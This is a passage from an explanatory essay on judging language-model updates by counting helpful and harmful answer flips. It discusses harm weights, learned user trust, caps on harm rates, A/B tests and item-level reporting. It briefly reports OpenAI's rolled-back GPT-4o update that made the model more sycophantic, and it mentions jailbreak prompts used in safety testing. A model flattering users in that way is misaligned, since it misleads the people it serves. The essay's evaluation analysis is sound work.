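If λ is 1, the last term disappears and only the net change matters. The results per 1,000 questions for the two invented updates are as follows.

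| Harm weight λ | Value of update A | Value of update B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +10 | −110 |
| 3 | 0 | −240 |
| 6 | −30 | −630 |

Dividing helpful flips by harmful ones gives the break-even weight, which is 3 for A and 1.15 for B. A developer can use these numbers without knowing λ exactly. Anyone who thinks a lost answer is even 20% worse than an unfixed error should reject B, while A is acceptable to anyone who puts λ below 3.

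Break-even weights vary widely across real changes. The table uses counts from Irankhah and Arif for search, from Zhang for models that reconsider their answers, and from Gupta, Surolia and colleagues for sorting mental-health conversations.

| Change | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 replaces keyword search (Natural Questions) | 1,422 | 63 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reconsiders mathematics answers | 381 | 44 | 8.7 |
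| GPT-5 mini receives labelled examples | 114 | 87 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reconsiders yes-or-no answers | 122 | 159 | 0.8 |

The search upgrade is a good choice under almost any harm weight, and the change in the last row lowers the score even without extra weight on harms. The harm weight matters most for changes like the one to GPT-5 mini, which raises the score modestly but harms nearly as many cases as it helps.

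Small counts make the break-even weight uncertain. Update A has only 40 flips, so its true break-even weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6. At λ = 2, A's value is +10, with a 95% interval from −6 to +26, so the test has not shown that A is worth deploying at that weight. B's value is −110, with an interval from −160 to −60, so B is clearly not worth deploying at that weight.

### Where the rule comes from

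Researchers who study web search have used this rule for more than a decade. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012), in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, pointed out that methods which improve search results on average often make them worse for many queries. In 2013, the Web Track of TREC, a series of shared tests organised by the US standards agency NIST, added a task on this trade-off, which Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014) describe in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*. The organisers compared each system with a baseline, query by query, and calculated

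risk-adjusted gain = (total gains − (1 + α) × total losses) ÷ number of queries

The harm weight, which multiplies each loss against the baseline, is 1 + α. In NIST's *Web Track results*, one entry from the University of Waterloo beat the baseline by 0.0026 at α = 0 on a measure of how many of the first 20 results are relevant to the query's possible meanings. At α = 1, it fell 0.0522 below the baseline. These two figures imply average gains of 0.0574 and average losses of 0.0548, so the entry scores below the baseline at any harm weight above about 1.05. On the other five measures, it was worse than the baseline even at α = 0.

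A year later, the organisers asked for systems that limited their losses against several baselines, as Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues (2015) report in *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* added a significance test, which divides the risk-adjusted gain by its standard error. Values above 2 or below −2 count as significant. At λ = 2, the value is 1.2 for update A and −4.3 for update B.

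Researchers have not agreed on a value for α. In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper found values from 1 to 20 in ten papers, which correspond to harm weights from 2 to 21. They suggest α = 1 as a reference point because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people feel a loss of money about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. Benham and colleagues warn that search results are not investments and that only user studies could confirm the number. How strongly people feel a loss also differs from how much it harms them, so loss aversion alone is a weak reason for a developer to choose λ = 2.

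The definition is also easy to misread, because α = 2 makes a loss count three times as much as a gain. Benham and colleagues recommend reporting the full multiplier, which is what λ represents here.

### Trust that users have learned

A better reason for a harm weight above 1 is that people learn when to rely on a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make worse decisions for some of these patients.

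Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. A worwho always accepted would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a simple pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square.

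Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had. For others, it also made errors on objects that the old version got right. The first update improved workers' results, but the second made results worse than no update would have, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The payments show what each flip cost a worker who knew exactly when to trust the old version.

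| Type of flip | Before the worker notices | After the worker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −20 cents | −4 cents |
| Helpful | 0 | +4 cents |

After a harmful flip, the worker at first accepts Marvin's answer and loses 16 cents instead of earning 4. Once they notice, they stop accepting it and earn nothing, which leaves them 4 cents worse off than before the update. A helpful flip is worth nothing at first because the worker doesn't yet trust Marvin on that object. The harm weight is therefore infinite just after the update and falls to 1 once the worker has adapted.

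Suppose updates A and B were versions of Marvin, and workers took 1,000 rounds to notice the changes. B would cost them $26 over those rounds and then earn them 80 cents more per 1,000 rounds than the old version, so they would need another 32,500 rounds to recover the loss. A would cost them $2, which they would recover in 2,500 rounds. Learned trust therefore justifies a high harm weight for a system that changes often or that people use rarely, and a weight near 1 for one that stays the same for years.

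The size of the effect depends on the payments, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes work. It also depends on whether people can see a pattern in the errors. If users cannot tell which questions a language model gets right, they can learn only how reliable it is overall. They then have no expectations about particular questions for scattered harmful flips to violate, and the net score describes the change in reliability well.

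In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifiers were better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct answers. Most updates involve a much smaller change in training data. Penalising new errors during training preserved more of the old correct answers, with little loss of performance at first and growing losses after that.

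Users also rely on different parts of a system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to each user's cases, which improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The improvement ranged from 3.9% for some users to 60.5% for another, so a single harm weight will suit some users better than others.

### Software, duties and groups

Programs can depend on a model's old answers as much as people can. If a program passes the model's output straight to another program, a single changed answer may stop the whole process. Xie and colleagues describe finding and repairing such failures as long and painful engineering work that often overshadows the benefits of a new model.

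But a corrected answer can break software too. Suppose a program subtracts one from every count because the old model always counted one too many. When the new model counts correctly, the program's results will be wrong. The cost here comes from churn, not just from harmful flips. If every flip costs a fraction k of the value of a correct answer, a helpful flip is worth 1 − k and a harmful flip costs 1 + k, so

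λ = (1 + k) ÷ (1 − k)

An update breaks even when k equals its net change divided by its churn, which is 50% for update A and 7% for update B. If the burden of fixing the surrounding software for each flip exceeds 7% of the benefit of a correct answer, B is not worth deploying.

A developer might also have a duty not to make anyone worse off, whatever the total benefit. To apply this duty, the developer has to know whose questions flipped, which a flip matrix doesn't show. Update A's 30 helpful and 10 harmful flips could be spread so that each user has three answers fixed and one broken, which leaves every user better off. The same flips could also fix answers for some users and break them for others, who would get nothing in return.

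A developer who is concerned about one group losing out has reason to report scores by group, which doesn't require flip counts. If all ten of A's harmful flips are questions in Welsh and none of its helpful flips are, the score for Welsh will fall. A developer who sees this can give Welsh questions more weight or set a minimum score for them. Flips are still useful for finding groups that nobody thought to check, because someone who reads the harmful flips may notice that they have something in common.

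### The "do no harm" debate

Statisticians disagree about whether a rational decision can count losses more heavily than gains. Their usual example is medicine, where a doctor may think it worse to cause a death with a new drug than to fail to prevent one by withholding it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, express this view as

value of treating = G × average effect − (L − G) × share harmed − cost of treatment

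Here G is the value of helping a patient and L is the loss from harming one. If treatment itself costs nothing, dividing by G gives the deployment rule above, with λ = L ÷ G. The utility is counterfactual because it depends on both what happened to the patient and what would have happened under the other option.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) objects that this reasoning can recommend the more dangerous of two options. Suppose a player must use either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. The second is better. But if the two outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 players, an average of six would die only with the first gun, five would die only with the second, and one would die with either. Switching to the second gun "saves" six and "kills" five, so anyone who counts a death caused by switching twice as heavily as a death prevented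 by it will stay with the first.

The same problem arises when a developer applies a harm weight to single runs of a language model. When rerun, the unchanged system described earlier lost about 50 correct answers and gained about 50. At λ = 2, that difference has a value of −50, so the rule would reject the rerun even though nothing in the system had changed. Run-to-run noise also moves the break-even weight towards 1. If chance added 50 flips in each direction to update A, its break-even weight would fall from 3 to 1.3.

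Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging over the randomness before comparing the options. Each player's chance of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so everyone gains. For a language model, the developer would estimate each question's success rate under both versions from repeated runs, add up the rises and the falls separately, and multiply the falls by λ. A question with a 50% success rate under both versions then counts as unchanged. With only a few runs per question, the estimates still contain some noise, so the developer also needs a repeat-run baseline.

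They don't reject the asymmetry in every case. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails for the one-sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and another fails for the one-seventh with a different condition. The numbers are the same as for the two guns, but switching antidotes harms particular people whom the old one would have saved. They also think a business could reasonably refuse to lose one-seventh of its existing customers even if it gained one-sixth.

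Another of their examples concerns a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The outcome for each customer is fixed but effectively random, so averaging may still make sense. Similarly, a language model at temperature zero may always fail on one wording of a question and always succeed on another, for no reason a user could know. Testing several wordings would show whether the model has lost an ability or fails only on particular wordings.

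Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the asymmetric rule in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Critics say the rule violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choices between gambles. Koch and colleagues prove that it satisfies them if an outcome includes what would have happened under the other options. It can violate them only if an outcome is defined as the final result alone. Anyone who calls the rule inconsistent for model updates is assuming that two systems with the same score are equally good, which is the point in dispute.

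They also apply the roulette numbers to bail. Suppose 83% of people awaiting trial would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 86% would if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% and causes it for 12%. A judge might reasonably prefer release, because the state would be causing the rearrests that result from bail. Whether λ = 2 is absurd or sensible therefore depends on the decision.

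Koch and colleagues criticise the averaging solution as well. It can be carried out in more than one way, and it violates the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. They also show that, under mild conditions, averaging makes the asymmetry irrelevant to the decision. For a single question, for example, the new version is better whenever its success rate is higher, whatever λ is. But a release covers many questions, and λ can still affect the decision when some success rates rise and others fall.

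### What the asymmetric rule costs

The simplest objection to a rule with λ above 1 is that it sometimes gives up correct answers. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make this objection for medicine in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, where they say that, in general, more people will die under such a rule. A developer who rejects update B at λ = 2 gives up 20 correct answers per 1,000 questions and should be able to say what users get in exchange.

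Sarvet and Stensrud also object that the rule favours whichever option counts as doing nothing. At λ = 2, a developer would not replace the old system with B. But if B had come first, replacing it with the old system would fix 130 answers and break 150, so the developer would reject that change too. Favouring the current version is reasonable if people have come to depend on it. A product with no users yet has no current version to protect, so λ should be 1.

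Another worry is that such preferences might be inconsistent from one choice to the next. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the value of an option depends on what else is available. The deployment rule avoids the worst case if λ is at least 1, because every update it accepts then raises the score, so a series of accepted updates can never lead back to the starting point. But the rule can reject each of two successive updates and still accept their combined change. Suppose version 2 fixes 15 of version 1's errors and breaks 10 answers, and version 3 restores those 10 but loses 6 of the 15 fixes. At λ = 2, the rule rejects the move from 1 to 2 and the move from 2 to 3, but accepts the move from 1 to 3, which fixes nine answers and breaks none. Developers should therefore compare each candidate directly with the version in use.

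In medicine, the strongest objection to counting individual harms may be that nobody can observe who was harmed, since a patient receives only one treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud instead define interventionist harm as a worse expected outcome from a treatment among patients with the same known characteristics, which experiments can measure. In their later *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that either definition leads to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. For a language model, the closest equivalent to interventionist harm is a lower average score in some category of questions. But the objection to counting individual harms is much weaker for model updates, because both versions can answer the same question.

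### Caps on the harm rate

Developers who can't agree on a harm weight can cap harmful flips instead, for example by rejecting any update that makes more than 2% of previously correct answers wrong. Xie and colleagues build a cap into training by minimising the new model's errors while keeping its negative flip rate below a fixed limit. They first considered allowing no harmful flips, which is very hard to guarantee.

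The cap should apply to the highest harm rate consistent with the test, not the observed rate. By the 3 ÷ n rule from the safety tests, zero harmful flips among 300 previously correct answers is still consistent with a true harm rate as high as about 1%. Update A broke 10 of 700 previously correct answers, or 1.4%, but the upper limit on its harm rate is about 2.4%, so the test doesn't show that A meets a 2% cap. If the observed rate stayed the same, the developer would need about 1,700 previously correct answers to show that it does.

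Because of noise, running the unchanged system twice gave an apparent harm rate of 7.1%, so a 2% cap on single runs would block every update, including one that changed nothing. The developer should either use success rates from repeated runs or cap only the harm above that baseline.

A cap is easy to explain and enforce, but it does not account for benefits. An update that fixed 200 errors and broke 20 of 700 correct answers would fail a 2% cap, while one that neither fixed nor broke anything would pass. Harmful flips carry no penalty up to the limit, and no benefit can justify exceeding it. A cap makes most sense where a developer has promised a certain level of stability, or where no number of gains elsewhere could make up for the losses.

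Harmful flips can also add up across updates. If each of ten updates breaks a different 1% of the answers the original version got right, the tenth version will have lost about 10% of them, even though every update stayed within a 1% cap. Comparing each new version with an older reference version as well as the current one would reveal this loss.

Separate limits for different domains prevent gains in one from hiding losses in another. If all ten of A's harmful flips came from 50 previously correct answers about drug interactions, the harm rate there would be 20%. But small domains provide little evidence. With 30 previously correct items and no harmful flips, the true harm rate could still be nearly 10%. A developer who wants a strict limit on a domain therefore has to write enough test questions for it.

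### What an A/B test can't count

Companies often run an A/B test before a full release. The test measures the net effect on real users, but it can only bound how many of them the change harmed, because each user sees only one version.

With success rates of 70% and 72%, those bounds are 0% and 28%. At λ = 2, the value of the update could be anywhere from +2 to −26 points. The test results are enough to decide only if the harm weight λ is below 1.07, because even the worst case, with 30% helped and 28% harmed, is then acceptable.

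*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that a decision-maker using data of this kind can apply only additive preferences, in which the total loss is a sum of separate losses for the outcome under each option. With only two options, every additive preference ranks them the same way as some ordinary preference based only on actual outcomes. A harm weight other than 1 is not additive, because it depends on which successes under the old version became failures under the new one. The data therefore can't support such a weight unless the change can't harm anyone, in which case the averages contain all the information.

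Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Kallus reanalysed a French experiment in which some unemployed people received counselling from a public agency and others from private firms. Moving people from private to public counselling would slightly raise their average chance of finding work within six months. Based on the averages alone, the change might harm nobody. When Kallus accounted for people's characteristics, the lower limit on the harmed share rose above zero, which showed that the change would harm some of them. But the method cannot identify every individual who would be harmed.

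Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with the same uncertainty by choosing the treatment rule with the smallest worst-case loss. When they applied this to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic test, the recommended rules varied substantially with the harm weight and the comparison policy. Sarvet and Stensrud see this as a weakness, because other reasonable ways of handling the uncertainty can lead to different decisions.

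A model developer can avoid much of this by replaying a sample of real requests through both versions and scoring the answers.

Replaying saved requests works best for the first answer in a conversation, because the user's later messages responded to the old version's answers. It can't show whether someone would have trusted the new answer, acted on it or come back the next day. People also tend to stop asking a system for things it does badly, so the saved requests may include too many tasks that the old version handled well and too few that only the new one can do. Replaying is useful for counting lost answers and an A/B test for measuring how users respond, so neither replaces the other.

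### Staged release and keeping the old version

All these rules treat deployment as a single choice for everyone, but developers can also release an update gradually. If 1% of users receive it first, a serious problem affects few people before someone notices. Rare problems can still go unnoticed. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, it takes about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and someone then has to recognise it as a failure. Like an A/B test, a staged release can't separate helped cases from harmed ones unless the developer also runs the old version in the background on some of the same requests.

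Keeping the old version available lets people who depend on it keep using it. But the developer has to pay to run and maintain both versions, and users have to notice that the new version does worse for them before they can switch back. The option therefore helps companies that test their own software against each version the most, and helps someone who asks an occasional question and has no reason to doubt the answer the least.

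OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began returning to the old version three days later because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable results.

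OpenAI's account gives no flip counts, and a flip matrix for its existing tests might not have revealed the problem, because a matrix shows only changes in what a test scores and the company's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. Replaying ordinary conversations through both versions could have helped if someone had scored the answers for flattery as well as correctness. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. In this case it was able to restore the previous version in about a day.

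## Should evaluation reports include the flip matrix?

A developer who has run two versions of a system on the same items can publish the flip matrix with almost no extra work. Developers usually publish totals instead, and outsiders seldom have the item-by-item results needed to compute the matrix themselves.

### What developers publish now

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each task is either passed or failed, these scores are consistent with harmful flips on anywhere from 0% to 27.4% of tasks.

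Developers give more detail in system cards, the long reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the models' safety by category, gives 95% intervals for some results, and describes a drop in one category of image tests as not statistically significant.

Some of these safety tests reveal helpful flips better than harmful ones. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also used prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models, and it notes that those models' lower refusal rates on these prompts are therefore expected. An old model gives relatively few correct answers on such tests, so there are fewer cases where the new model could do worse. Requests chosen without regard to the old model's performance would give a fairer count of harmful flips.

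The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives separate totals for correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declines fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. The two totals are more informative than the net score alone, but they don't show how many of Mythos 5.1's incorrect answers are to questions that Mythos 5 got right and how many are to questions that Mythos 5 declined.

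Some academic papers, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), publish enough data for readers to fill in the flip matrix themselves. That paper compares models with McNemar's test and releases all 19 models' scores on every item, so readers can do this for any of the 171 possible pairs.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to report the average paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two systems' item scores. When answers are simply right or wrong, a reader can work out the flip matrix from these figures and the two averages. Rearranging the earlier formula for the standard error gives

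churn = number of items × standard error² + net change²

For update B, the share of questions whose result flipped is 1,000 × 0.0167² + 0.02², or about 28%. The correlation between scores before and after the update is 0.32 for update B and 0.90 for update A, whose answers changed much less. A developer who already publishes a paired standard error would therefore reveal nothing new by publishing the four counts. This calculation doesn't work if the developer averaged several answers per question or adjusted the standard error for related questions.

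### Sharing results item by item

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) write in *Every Eval Ever* that explaining why scores differ often requires the individual results, citing *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (Burnell and colleagues, *Science*, 2023). Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format for evaluation results and a public database, which covered more than 22,000 models by May 2026. Item-level results go in an optional second file. Converters can produce that file from the logs of three widely used evaluation tools, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, if the logs contain the individual answers.

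Old records can be poor baselines, though. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of results include the temperature setting and 27% name the service or software that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each item with the published record. On one test of factual knowledge, about 8% of the scores differed. On another test, the two runs used different examples, although both followed the same instructions. On a third, the published answers from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero. A developer who used that record as the "old version" would count some items as helpful flips only because the blank answers had been fixed.

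*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing item-level data should be the norm. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Item-level data can also help find faulty questions. On a few MMLU items, some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse than weaker models, which can indicate a wrong answer key. Someone reviewing flips could check those items first.

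### A minimal report

Here is a short report for update B, using counts from the invented 1,000-item test and invented repeat runs.

| Measure | Update B |
|---|---|
| Correct both times | 570 |
| Harmful flips | 130 |
| Helpful flips | 150 |
| Wrong both times | 150 |
| Net change (95% interval) | +2.0 points (−1.3 to +5.3) |
| Harmful flips, share of all items | 13.0% |
| Harm rate, share of items correct before (95% interval) | 18.6% (15.9% to 21.6%) |
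| Helpful flips, share of all items | 15.0% |
| Recovery rate, share of items wrong before (95% interval) | 50.0% (44.4% to 55.6%) |
| Churn when the old version runs twice | 10.0% |
| Churn when the new version runs twice | 8.0% |

The two repeat runs average 9% churn, about a third of the 28% between versions, so chance alone can't explain the changes. The interval for the harm rate accounts for the limited number of questions, but it doesn't correct for chance flips, which raise that rate.

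The report should also break the results down by domain.

| Domain | Items | Correct before | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 180 | 18 | 78 | +20.0 points | 10.0% |
| Science | 250 | 190 | 30 | 30 | 0.0 | 15.8% |
| History | 250 | 180 | 32 | 27 | −2.0 | 17.8% |
| Law | 200 | 150 | 50 | 15 | −17.5 | 33.3% |

The gain in mathematics and the loss in law are both too large to be chance, even after a correction for testing four domains. A third of the correct answers about law were lost. Ordinary scores by domain would have shown the loss in law but no change in science, where 60 outcomes flipped.

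Developers should choose the domains, and any limits on losses, before they see the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a reporting format for high-stakes uses, asks for minimum scores in advance so that nobody can pick a threshold to fit the result. The researchers hadn't set any for their own trial. Their system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two of the qualities they scored.

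The last part of the report is a review of some of the flips. For example, the developer could draw 50 of update B's 130 harmful flips at random, rerun both versions several times on each, and have someone read the answers.

| Finding | Harmful flips reviewed |
|---|---|
| Old version usually right, new version usually wrong | 30 |
| Difference disappears on rerunning | 11 |
| Answer key wrong or disputed | 5 |
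| New answer correct, but the scoring software missed it | 4 |

This suggests that about 78 of the 130 harmful flips are real losses, give or take 14. A similar review of helpful flips would keep the comparison fair. The report also needs to state the exact versions, their settings and the rule for missing answers.

### Objections

Someone who reads "130 harmful flips" may assume that the update caused all of them. The repeat runs guard against this. Leaving out the counts would not remove the noise, because the net change is the difference between the same two counts. It would also hide how little evidence a result may rest on. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that a significant difference in its own comparisons can come down to a handful of questions. Six helpful flips and no harmful ones are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided exact McNemar test, whether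 the evaluation has 50 questions or 5,000.

A low flip rate may also mean only that a model is accurate. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options in multiple-choice questions and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, this share fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since the correct option can't be chosen every time if the choice changes. With K options and each tried in every position,

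share of questions that change ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can change its choice on at most 20% of them. Flips between model versions have a similar limit, so reports should never give a flip rate without the accuracy of both versions, which can be calculated from the four counts in the flip matrix. A model can also be consistent but wrong. Ok and colleagues note that one method reduced changes partly by settling on the same wrong option.

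The choice of old model is harder to guard against because it can reverse the result. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A flip matrix also depends on which old model is chosen. The fairest baseline is the model that most users will be switching from, in its current form. Old scores may not describe that form, since OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched. Publishing item-level results for several models lets readers choose another baseline.

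Another risk of publishing questions and answers is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that published items are easier to filter out of training data, and suggests keeping some questions secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication. It offers no measurements showing that the benefits outweigh the leaks. But a flip matrix can be reported without publishing any questions, and its four counts reveal nothing about individual items. Evaluators could also publish a list that gives each secret question a random number and marks whether each model got it right. Readers could then compare any two models, although they could not check the answer key.

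Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding expensive tests of agents. A developer can reduce the cost of repeat runs by rerunning only a random sample of items. With 250 of the 1,000 items, a baseline churn of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from update B's 28% but not to judge a small update like A.

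Cacioli recommends reporting churn beside accuracy and calculates that three answers per question are enough for reliable measurement. That estimate is optimistic. The reliability score is high largely because some questions are much harder than others, so even a few answers put them in roughly the right order. Those answers may still be weak evidence of whether the model's performance on one question has changed. A model with an even chance of answering correctly will be right all three times or wrong all three times in a quarter of cases. Three runs can give a useful average baseline, but the items that matter most need more runs.

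Tasks without a right answer, such as writing a letter, have no "correct before" group, so their harm rate is undefined. A developer can instead show people the old and new answers side by side, without labels and in random order, and count how often they prefer each one. Reporting both counts and the ties keeps improvements separate from regressions. If nobody can say which answer is better, the developer can still report how many answers changed in substance.

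The last objection is that a developer might copy an old model's mistakes to look compatible. This is a problem for the measure Cai and colleagues used, which divides harmful flips by the new model's errors. Suppose update B had left 50 more of the old errors unfixed. Its score would fall from 720 to 670, below the old system's 700, but the share of its errors that are new would improve from 46.4% to 39.4%. The harm rate would stay at 18.6%, and the recovery rate would drop from 50.0% to 33.3%. A developer therefore gains nothing by copying old errors if the report gives both rates.

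### A precedent from medicine

Medical researchers have already tried to turn a matrix of changes into a single score. Doctors use statistical models to sort patients into categories by their risk of a disease. To test whether adding a new input, such as a scan result, improves a model, researchers look at which patients move to a higher or lower risk category. Moving up is right for people who later get the disease ("events") and wrong for people who don't ("non-events").

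In 2008, Pencina and colleagues proposed a summary called the net reclassification index, or net reclassification improvement:

NRI = (share of events moved up − share moved down) + (share of non-events moved down − share moved up)

The proposal spread quickly, and by 2013 about 800 papers had cited it and used its abbreviation, according to *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013). The paper uses data on 5,878 people, 209 of whom developed coronary heart disease, to show how the index can mislead. Adding a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries to the risk model gave an index of +0.164 at a 10% risk threshold. This was the sum of +0.191 for people who developed the disease (events) and −0.027 for those who did not (non-events).

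Those two shares refer to groups of very different sizes. About 36 people in every 1,000 had the disease, so the new model correctly flagged about seven more of them. It also wrongly flagged about 26 more of the 964 who stayed healthy. The index was positive even though the share of people misclassified rose by about two percentage points. The new model could still be better if finding one future patient matters more than avoiding about four false alarms, but a doctor can't see that trade-off from the index.

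A Swiss study of hospital readmissions, *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*, gives a more extreme example. It compared two risk models with a third that served as the standard.

| Model | Events | Non-events | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE+ | +1.01% | +3.27% | 0.042 |
| Epic | +71.54% | −67.24% | 0.043 |

LACE+ barely differed from the standard, both for people who were readmitted and for those who weren't. The Epic model moved most people in both groups into a higher risk category. Anyone who saw only the index would think the two models were equally good.

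The index can also be positive when a new measurement adds no information. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) found in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that this is likely on a large test set if the model's risk estimates are inaccurate. One version of the index has no risk categories and counts every change in predicted risk, however small. In the heart disease data, predicted risk changed by less than one percentage point for 53% of the healthy people.

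Warnings about the net reclassification index did not guarantee good reporting. *Net reclassification improvement* (2014), a review of 67 papers in leading medical journals, found incomplete methods, wrong calculations and common misinterpretations. *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score for Asian and American Indian women in military service* still adds the index's two parts and treats any positive total as an improvement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 measures, leaves the index off its list of essentials but includes net benefit, which weighs the patients a model correctly flags against its false alarms.

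### Can one number summarise the matrix?

Subtracting the harm rate from the recovery rate would repeat the mistake in the medical index, because the two rates have different denominators.

| Change | Recovery rate − harm rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system run again (50 fixed, 50 broken) | +9.5 points | 0.0 |
| Update A | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Update B | +31.4 | +2.0 |
| System with 950 of 1,000 correct (19 fixed, 19 broken) | +36.0 | 0.0 |

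The unchanged system appears to improve the most, even more than update A, although its score didn't move. Multiplying each rate by the share of items it applies to corrects the error, but the result is just the net change. Kerr and colleagues find the same for the medical index, where weighting the two parts by group size gives the change in the share of people misclassified.

A single number can't show both how much a system improved and how much it broke. Ok and colleagues found a similar problem with a common measure of bias towards particular option letters. The measure multiplies how often a model's choice changes by how strongly the changing choices favour some letters, so two models can get the same score for opposite reasons. They recommend reporting both factors alongside accuracy.

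A developer who needs one number to rank updates can use the net change, or subtract from it an extra penalty for harmful flips, using a stated harm weight. If the report prints the four counts beside that number, readers who prefer a different weight can recalculate it.

### Where the matrix should be standard

There is also an argument from medicine for leaving the matrix out. Kerr and colleagues say that a table of who moved between risk categories can be interesting, but it is easier and more informative to look at how each model classifies people with and without the disease. Movement within the table does not make one model better than the other. The same reasoning applies to someone choosing a language model for a new product. They have no old version to protect, so they can rely on each candidate's score, with an interval, on the kinds of task that matter.

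The same applies to leaderboards, which would need a separate matrix for every pair of models. It makes more sense for them to publish item-level results and compare models correctly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about which of two models ranked higher were supported only after pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons. A net score is also enough for early experiments that nobody will deploy, and for tests on which both versions are so accurate that few harmful flips are possible.

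On very small tests, developers should give the counts but not emphasise the rates. When Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the answer options, GPT-4o lost five of its 39 correct answers. That is a harm rate of 12.8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 27%.

The flip matrix should be standard when a new version replaces one that people or programs already rely on, and for compression and faster serving, which are not supposed to change answers. It should also be standard for tools, retrieval and second attempts, where developers can use the counts to decide whether to build a gate that controls when these are used. Safety evaluations should keep separate matrices for harmful and benign requests, because adding them together would combine results from two different groups, as the medical index does.
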